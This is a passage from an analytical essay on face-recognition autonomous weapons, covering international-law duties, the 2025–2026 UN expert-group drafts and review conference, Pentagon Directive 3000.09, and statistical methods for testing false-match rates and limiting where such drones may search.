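The article's case is also strongest for weapons that attack tanks, ships and missiles, which it describes as the great majority of autonomous weapons. It accepts that when nobody is fighting, it will be practically impossible for a machine to tell fighters without uniforms from civilians. It adds that human soldiers have the same difficulty and often have to hold their fire until someone takes part in hostilities. An army would want face recognition largely so that it could attack fighters without uniforms when they are not fighting. To do so, it would have to rely on the intelligence behind the watchlist. The article's examples are about recognising uniforms and weapons, and do not cover that intelligence.

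An operator can sometimes foresee whom the weapon will strike. The operator can confine it to a small area, and London's police cameras suggest that false matches among strangers can be rare and steady from year to year. The article adds that an element of chance makes a system harder to predict but not wholly unpredictable. On a particular street, though, the operator often won't be able to foresee whom the weapon will strike, because the operator doesn't know which relatives are at home or how many people will have covered their faces.

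The argument therefore doesn't rule out every use of the weapon, but it is strong against many uses. Rosenzweig and Pacholska suggest a legal basis for this narrower case. They write that using too unreliable a system could breach a duty of care, and that a mistaken attack caused by a false match should then count as indiscriminate. They reject any demand for 100 percent accuracy but don't say how reliable a system must be.

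### A known average or a particular attack

How certain an attacker must be depends partly on whether an operator may rely on an average. Gunners routinely do this. They know how widely their shells scatter, and the law does not require them to predict where each one will land. The operator of the lottery drone, which attacks a stranger about once in 100 flights, seems to be in the same position.

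Shells scatter around a point the gunner has chosen, so he can try to find out who lives near it, but the lottery drone may attack anyone it passes, perhaps several streets from where the operator expected to find his target. The operator can reduce this problem by limiting where the drone searches, but he then has to know who will be in that area.

Few targets have an identical twin, so on average the twin drone would very rarely attack the wrong man. But an operator who knows that his target's twin lives in the same town can't defend an attack by citing that average, because his risk of attacking the wrong man is about one in two.

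Relatives raise the same difficulty in a milder form. An average error rate measured on strangers is a poor guide to how often the weapon would misidentify people on a street where the target's family lives. The duties to verify targets and take precautions apply to each attack, so what the operator knows or could feasibly find out about a particular attack should take precedence over the average.

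An attacker should not have to foresee which passer-by the software might falsely match. That would be impossible with the lottery drone, and attackers using artillery don't have to foresee whom they will hit by mistake either. But the attacker should need good reason to believe that the average applies to the planned attack, which means the same software and threshold, similar pictures and no known double of the target in the area. No court seems to have decided this.

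How long a single attack can last also matters. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* holds that a machine can't carry out an attack in the legal sense. On this view, a person attacks by launching the machine, and everything afterwards is a process being carried out, like the flight of a shell. If that is right, the operator has to finish the legal assessment before launch, and it has to remain true until the strike. With a drone, that could be days, rather than the minutes a shell takes to land. At talks in Geneva in 2026, Ireland's delegate warned that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a weapon operates in space and time, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

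### The December 2025 draft

Those talks were about rules specifically for autonomous weapons. A group of experts held them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and had spent three years working on a list of possible rules. The group called the list "elements of an instrument" to leave open whether the rules would become a treaty. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances of use.

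The part about limiting effects closely follows Article 51. The requirement to anticipate them is more explicit than anything in that article, but the draft doesn't specify whether the operator must anticipate the effects of a whole campaign or of each mission. A general might expect 100 wrongful attacks in a campaign of 10,000 attacks, yet be unable to say anything useful about the next one. The words about the circumstances of use suggest that the requirement applies to the particular mission, which is also the more sensible reading.

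The draft also listed measures that states "should" take, including limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. Another was to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out face-recognition weapons, since they target people. But it was a recommendation, and the drafters may have meant "military objectives", a term that lawyers often use for fighters as well as objects. The campaign group Article 36 did not think an earlier version went so far, noting in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that it lacked a prohibition on anti-personnel systems.

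### What changed before the vote on 4 September 2026

Later drafts added that autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Delegates argued about these words in the final week, according to another United Nations transcript. Ukraine's delegate wanted to keep predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", because any responsible commander would want a weapon with both. Australia preferred to ask for "adequately" predictable weapons. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, but was willing to accept "sufficiently predictable".

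The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September without any of the four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. The table compares the December draft with what delegates and Human Rights Watch have reported about the final version.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
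|---|---|---|
| No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Prohibition | Not among the reported deletions |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Recommended | Not among the reported deletions |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that can't comply with the law | Included, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Cut from the draft of 3 September |
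| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable | Absent, added in 2026 | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Deleted |

These reports are not enough to conclude that the ban on effects nobody can anticipate, or the limits on time, place and target type, survived. A week after the vote, Austria's delegate regretted "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute but did not identify them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. At that meeting, the group's chair said the report contained prohibitions, measures for human control and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. This suggests that some duty to anticipate effects remains, though not necessarily in the December wording. The authoritative text is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3,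 listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

Removing the word "predictable" probably has little immediate legal effect. The report is not a treaty, and a United Nations transcript of the last day shows that Türkiye put on record that it creates no new obligations. Commanders still have to verify targets and limit the effects of their attacks, which requires some ability to predict what the weapon will do. But the word would have given future negotiators an agreed starting point and lawyers something specific to ask of an army that wanted to use such a weapon.

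A less noticed dispute, over which weapons the rules should cover, could matter more for face recognition. The draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, except where the people planning an attack had already chosen a specific target or group of targets. The chair explained on 4 September that such a group meant one the attackers had determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and not a class of targets from which the system chooses what to attack.

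The rules ought to cover a watchlist drone, since its software decides which people in the street are the ones on the list. But a government that wanted to use one could argue that the rules don't apply, because commanders chose every name and the watchlist is therefore a specific group of targets. Bangladesh's delegate wanted the phrase "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a human had determined each individual target, and argued that this would make the weapon's behaviour more predictable.

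### Whether new rules are needed

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. The ICRC contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which flies on a distinct and predictable path, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

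A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would resolve much more of this problem than a ban on unpredictable weapons, because no one would need to work out how certain a match has to be. Under a ban on unpredictable weapons, an army could argue that the twin drone is highly predictable once the army knows where the twin lives, and that a face-recognition weapon is predictable enough in an empty valley. Lawyers would have to settle each case on evidence that the army held. But a ban on targeting people would also prohibit face-guided drones in cases where they would have killed fewer civilians than a bomb. Supporters have to believe that such cases would be rare, or that armies would not limit the drones to them.

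bdnews24 (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

They are right that the existing rules already apply to these weapons and forbid many uses of them. But those rules depend on words such as "feasible", "doubt" and "reasonable", which armies already interpret differently. Face recognition makes these differences more important, because an operator can set the threshold to match the degree of certainty his government accepts. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. A new treaty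 could at least oblige armies to limit where and for how long such a weapon searches, though it would not remove every disagreement.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations, including a majority of the Convention's parties. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Brazil and six other countries proposed that the conference begin negotiations.

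After five days, in the early hours of 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled for the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

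The new mandate runs until 2028. The Convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could still prevent the instrument from becoming binding, or refuse to agree unless its limits are weakened. States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, but it would bind only those that joined.

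## What tests and limits on use can establish

Until governments agree on new rules, each state decides for itself whether a new weapon is lawful and how thoroughly to test it. Before an army first used a face-recognition weapon on a real mission, it would have to find out how well operators can predict what the weapon will do.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol doesn't specify who should carry out the review or what tests it should include, and it doesn't require the state to publish the result.

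Reviewers normally judge a weapon by its expected use. A rifle passes review even though a soldier could murder someone with it, because it shoots where the soldier points it. The expected use of a face-recognition weapon includes using software to select whom to attack. A lawyer therefore needs to know how often the software makes false matches, among which people and in what lighting, to judge whether an army can direct the weapon at lawful targets.

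The words "some or all circumstances" allow a conditional answer, so reviewers could approve the weapon for open country but forbid it over markets. These conditions protect people only if someone writes them into the operator's orders. A review done years before a mission also can't account for the particular people the weapon might mistake for the target, such as the target's brothers.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

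The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds rules on testing autonomous weapons.

The June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive. In mid-August, *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), still showed the version of 25 January 2023. It is unclear whether a new version was in force by December. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but such notices are not always public.

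The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023 version) requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it, and will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get the operator's input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". The deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must then give Congress its reasons within 30 days.

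Under the directive, an attack on a wrongly matched stranger would be an "unintended engagement". The directive requires developers to reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no number. No single number would suit every setting, but without one, the officials who approve a weapon also decide what level is acceptable. In 2023 the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

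A drone sent after one named man might not need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, and it lets them use software to identify potential targets. A lawyer could argue that the operator selected the man by putting him on the watchlist. That argument is weak for a drone searching a busy street, because the directive's own example is a homing missile whose crew follow procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the directive's update to tighten the definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon would still need realistic testing and a legal review.

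The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, has some evidence of how Pentagon teams treat such guidance in practice. It surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. Testing is partly meant to find risks, so the uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, though some of the projects were at an early stage.

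The Pentagon is also trying to move faster. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new directive shortened testing. A September memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones called for legal reviews within 10 days and barred repeat safety reviews unless a material change created new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November. A counter-drone weapon that picks the wrong target will usually destroy a machine, but a weapon that targets people could kill the wrong person, so 10 days would be enough only if the test evidence already existed.

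Two Pentagon officials wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which autonomous systems are expanded (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Combat can show whether a drone flies through jamming and hits something, but it is a bad way to find false matches, because the army may record someone killed by mistake as a fighter.

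### What a clean test proves

Suppose a weapon flies n independent test missions without attacking the wrong person. If it attacks the wrong person on a share p of missions, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Testers can work out the highest p that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate. An army needs about 300 missions without a wrongful attack to show that the rate is below one in 100. It needs about 300,000 faces without a false match to show that the false-match rate is below one in 100,000, and about 3 million for the rate of one in a million used in earlier examples. Tests of that size are possible, since London's police cameras scan more than 3 million faces in a year.

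The upper limit is not an estimate of the error rate. After 300 missions without a wrongful attack, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 1 in 100. Over 10,000 missions, that could mean anything from no wrongful attacks to nearly 100.

If the weapon makes mistakes during the test, it needs more missions to show the same thing.

| Wrongful attacks in the test | Missions needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 |
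|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 3 | about 775 |

Testers have to fix the rules beforehand, including how many attempts a maker gets. A weapon that errs on average once in 100 missions has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without an error. If its maker can start again after each failure, and has ten attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40 percent. A good weapon can also fail, since one that errs on average once in 1,000 missions has about a one in four chance of making a mistake in 300.

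Engineers can learn more from a test by looking at the scores as well as counting the errors. If the match threshold is 0.7, a test in which no stranger scored above 0.4 is better evidence than one in which several strangers scored 0.69. They can also fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it to estimate how rarely a stranger would reach 0.7. But the curve is based on the people in the test, so if none of them was related to the target, engineers can't use it to predict how his brother would score.

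### Trials that share a crowd, a camera or a family

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, which tests of face recognition rarely provide. In the National Physical Laboratory's live test, for instance, three people caused all seven false alerts at one threshold. If the software always gave the same result for the same person, 300,000 sightings of 3,000 people would count as only 3,000 trials, and the upper limit would be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

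Usually the results for one person agree only partly. If each person appears k times and c is the correlation between results for the same person, from 0 to 1, then

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

With 100 sightings per person and a correlation of 0.5, 300,000 sightings count as about 5,900 independent trials, so the upper limit is about 1 in 2,000.

Laboratories can easily produce many test results by pairing photographs of different people. With 780 people, there are more than 300,000 possible pairs, but each person appears in 779 of them, so one unusual face can affect hundreds of results.

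If the drone camera used in every test overexposes faces when the sun is low, filming a hundred new crowds at noon won't reveal the fault. Simulated missions, which the GGE on LAWS draft recommended, can also miss problems. If the designers modeled the light or scarves incorrectly, every run will contain the same error.

Fifty test flights past one man and his brother mainly measure how alike those two men look. The false-match rate assumed earlier for relatives was 2 percent. To show that the rate for brothers is lower than that, testers would need to try about 150 pairs of brothers from different families and get no false matches.

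Testers need many more missions when conditions vary. Suppose they want to cover missions with and without relatives, with bare and covered faces, by day and at dusk, and at short and long range, which makes 16 combinations. If they spread 300 clean missions evenly, each combination gets about 19, and the true error rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 15 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 in every combination would take 4,800 clean missions.

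### A test of the operator's forecasts

A weapon could pass all these tests even if its operators could not tell a dangerous mission from a safe one. To check this, testers would have to ask operators to predict which missions would be dangerous, then compare those predictions with what happened.

In such a test, volunteers, including whole families, would play the people on a street. A drone without a charge would search for one of them and record whom it would have attacked and when. Testers would then note who was within range of the imaginary explosion. Before each run, an operator would receive what he might have in war, such as a photograph of the target, a file on his habits and relatives, a map and a weather forecast. He would write down:

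- the chance that the drone attacks the target, someone else or nobody;
- who is most likely to be wrongly matched;
- how many bystanders will be within range of the blast;
- whether he would launch.

The runs would include ordinary scenes as well as difficult ones, in random order, and someone independent of the weapon's developers would choose them.

| Scene | Why it is hard to forecast |
|---|---|
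| The target's brother or cousin is in the crowd | The file sometimes leaves him out |
| Many people wear scarves or hats | The operator may not know how much this raises the false match rate |
| The target is absent | Every match is false, but the file says he is probably there |
| The target's children or colleagues are beside him | A correct match would still hurt bystanders |

Testers would score the forecasts for calibration and for how well they separate safe runs from dangerous ones. They should also compare the forecasts with a baseline that gives every run the same average risk. If trained operators can't beat that baseline, the weapon is no more predictable to them than the lottery drone. Giving some operators better files and others more practice would show which improves forecasts more.

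Hard scenes make mistakes common enough to study, but they also make the weapon look worse than it would be on ordinary missions. Suppose a brother is present in half the runs, and the drone attacks the wrong person in 10 percent of those runs and in 0.1 percent of the others. The overall error rate in the test is about 5 percent. If a brother is present on only 5 percent of real missions, the expected rate there is

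(0.05 × 10%) + (0.95 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.6%

Most of that remaining risk depends on how often brothers are present, which the army has to learn from intelligence.

The most useful result would come from the runs that operators chose to launch. If they turned down 400 of 700 independent runs and the other 300 involved no wrongful attacks, the army could expect fewer than one wrongful attack per 100 launches, provided its real missions resembled the test. If operators turned down nearly every run, the army would learn that the weapon was of little use to it.

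The test would assume that every name on the watchlist belonged there. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. On that view, an army would have to test software that compiles watchlists as strictly as it tests the drone. It could have independent analysts check a random sample of names against the evidence for each, though it may be impossible to establish whether some of the names belong on the list.

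### The nearest published tests

In the tests described earlier, the National Physical Laboratory used real crowds, the BRIAR programme used drones, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues used forecasts, but no published test appears to combine all three.

The closest published military test is probably one that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. This is a realistic test of whether a drone can hit a moving target, but it provides little evidence about false matches because, as in Zaporizhzhia, the drones were targeting objects, not faces. Armies may have run more relevant tests in secret, but outsiders can't rely on results they haven't seen.

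### Limits on time, place and target

An army could keep its existing software and use the weapon only where mistakes are unlikely. Missile crews already do something similar when they make sure only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Limits on time and area are easy to enforce because the drone can shut itself down when its time runs out or it reaches the boundary, even without a radio link.

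Such limits mainly reduce the number of strangers the drone scans. The table uses the earlier false match rates of one in a million for a stranger and 2 percent for a relative.

| Search | Strangers | Relatives | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, all day | 4,995 | 5 | 0.105 |
| Target's yard, ten minutes | 15 | 5 | 0.100 |
| Empty road far from his home, ten minutes | 20 | 0 | 0.00002 |
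| Same road, with his brother beside him | 20 | 1 | 0.020 |

Limiting the search to the yard hardly reduces the risk, because the target's relatives are still there. Moving the search to the empty road reduces the risk by a factor of about 5,000, but the presence of just one brother in the car raises it again by a factor of a thousand. Limits on the search area therefore need to keep the drone away from the target's family, so the operator has to know where the family is.

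A short time window also keeps the operator's information recent, although the target could still surrender at the last moment. But it gives the drone fewer chances to see his face clearly, so a commander may want a longer window after several failed attempts.

The risk of mistaken identity falls furthest when the operator expects only one person. Suppose an informant says that the target will come alone to a hut, and the informant has a 90 percent chance of being right. If the informant is wrong, another man will come instead. With a false match rate of one in 10,000 for strangers, more than 99.99 percent of matches would be correct if the other man were a stranger. If he were the target's brother and had a 20 percent chance of being matched, about 98 percent would be correct. If he were the target's identical twin, about 90 percent would be correct.

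When an informant has already told the operator who will be there, the face match serves as a veto, and the software stops the attack if it doesn't recognise the man who arrives. This is much safer than using face recognition to search for targets, but it can't correct a false accusation by the informant.

An isolated place also protects bystanders from the blast, though the drone may not detect someone asleep inside the hut. Isolation also means there may be no witnesses if the drone kills the wrong man, or kills the intended target after he has dropped his rifle.

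### Recalling the weapon

An option to recall the drone could help if someone surrenders or a child approaches late in an attack. It works only if someone is watching, the radio link holds and there is time to react. A drone that dives from 60 metres away at 20 metres a second hits its target in three seconds. Hindustan Times reports that jamming along the front in Ukraine is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Jamming makes drones that need no link attractive.

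Designers have to decide what the drone does when it loses the operator's signal. If it breaks off, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer, but if it carries on, the operator can no longer recall it. A link good enough for reliable recall is usually also good enough for a person to check the match and approve the attack first, so a recall option offers the most protection where an army has the least need for an autonomous weapon.

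### Retesting after changes

Limits on use and test results lose their value if the weapon changes. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. It also requires testing after smaller changes, to check that critical safety features still work. The directive calls for developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly, but an army that updates its software every week can't fly 300 new test missions after each update.

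The army can test updated software by replaying recorded video. If it has kept the pictures of 300,000 faces from an earlier test, engineers can run them through the new software overnight and examine every decision that has changed. This doesn't work for a new camera, which would have produced different pictures. After many updates, developers may also fit the software to those recordings, so testers need some that the developers have never seen.

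Small adjustments should count as changes too, including lowering the match threshold or the minimum image quality, which an operator may be able to do in a few seconds. Even if the software stays the same, each new person on the watchlist may have relatives whom the weapon could mistake for the target. Engineers can't retest the weapon for each target, so someone has to repeat the check on the target's family before every mission.

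### Would armed forces want what remains?

Under all these limits, an army could still send a drone to a remote road to wait a few minutes for one well-known commander who travels alone. Some forces, most likely special operations units, would want to do this, especially if he were beyond the range of a radio link. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but says people must be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). An operator could be reasonably confident of that on the remote road.

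Such opportunities are rare. Fighters who dress like civilians mostly live in towns, near their families, and the limits would keep the drone out of those places. Most soldiers on a jammed front line do not need to know an enemy's name before they attack him. According to US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though a Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical decisions (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Speed is a stronger reason for autonomy against incoming missiles than against a man analysts have followed for months.

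An army that bought the drone for remote roads could also use it to search a market, where there would be many more targets. It might need to change only a few settings. To make the limits last, the army would have to lock them into the software and require approval from outside the unit to change them. These measures would not restrict people who build their own drones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warns that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or make autonomous weapons, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).
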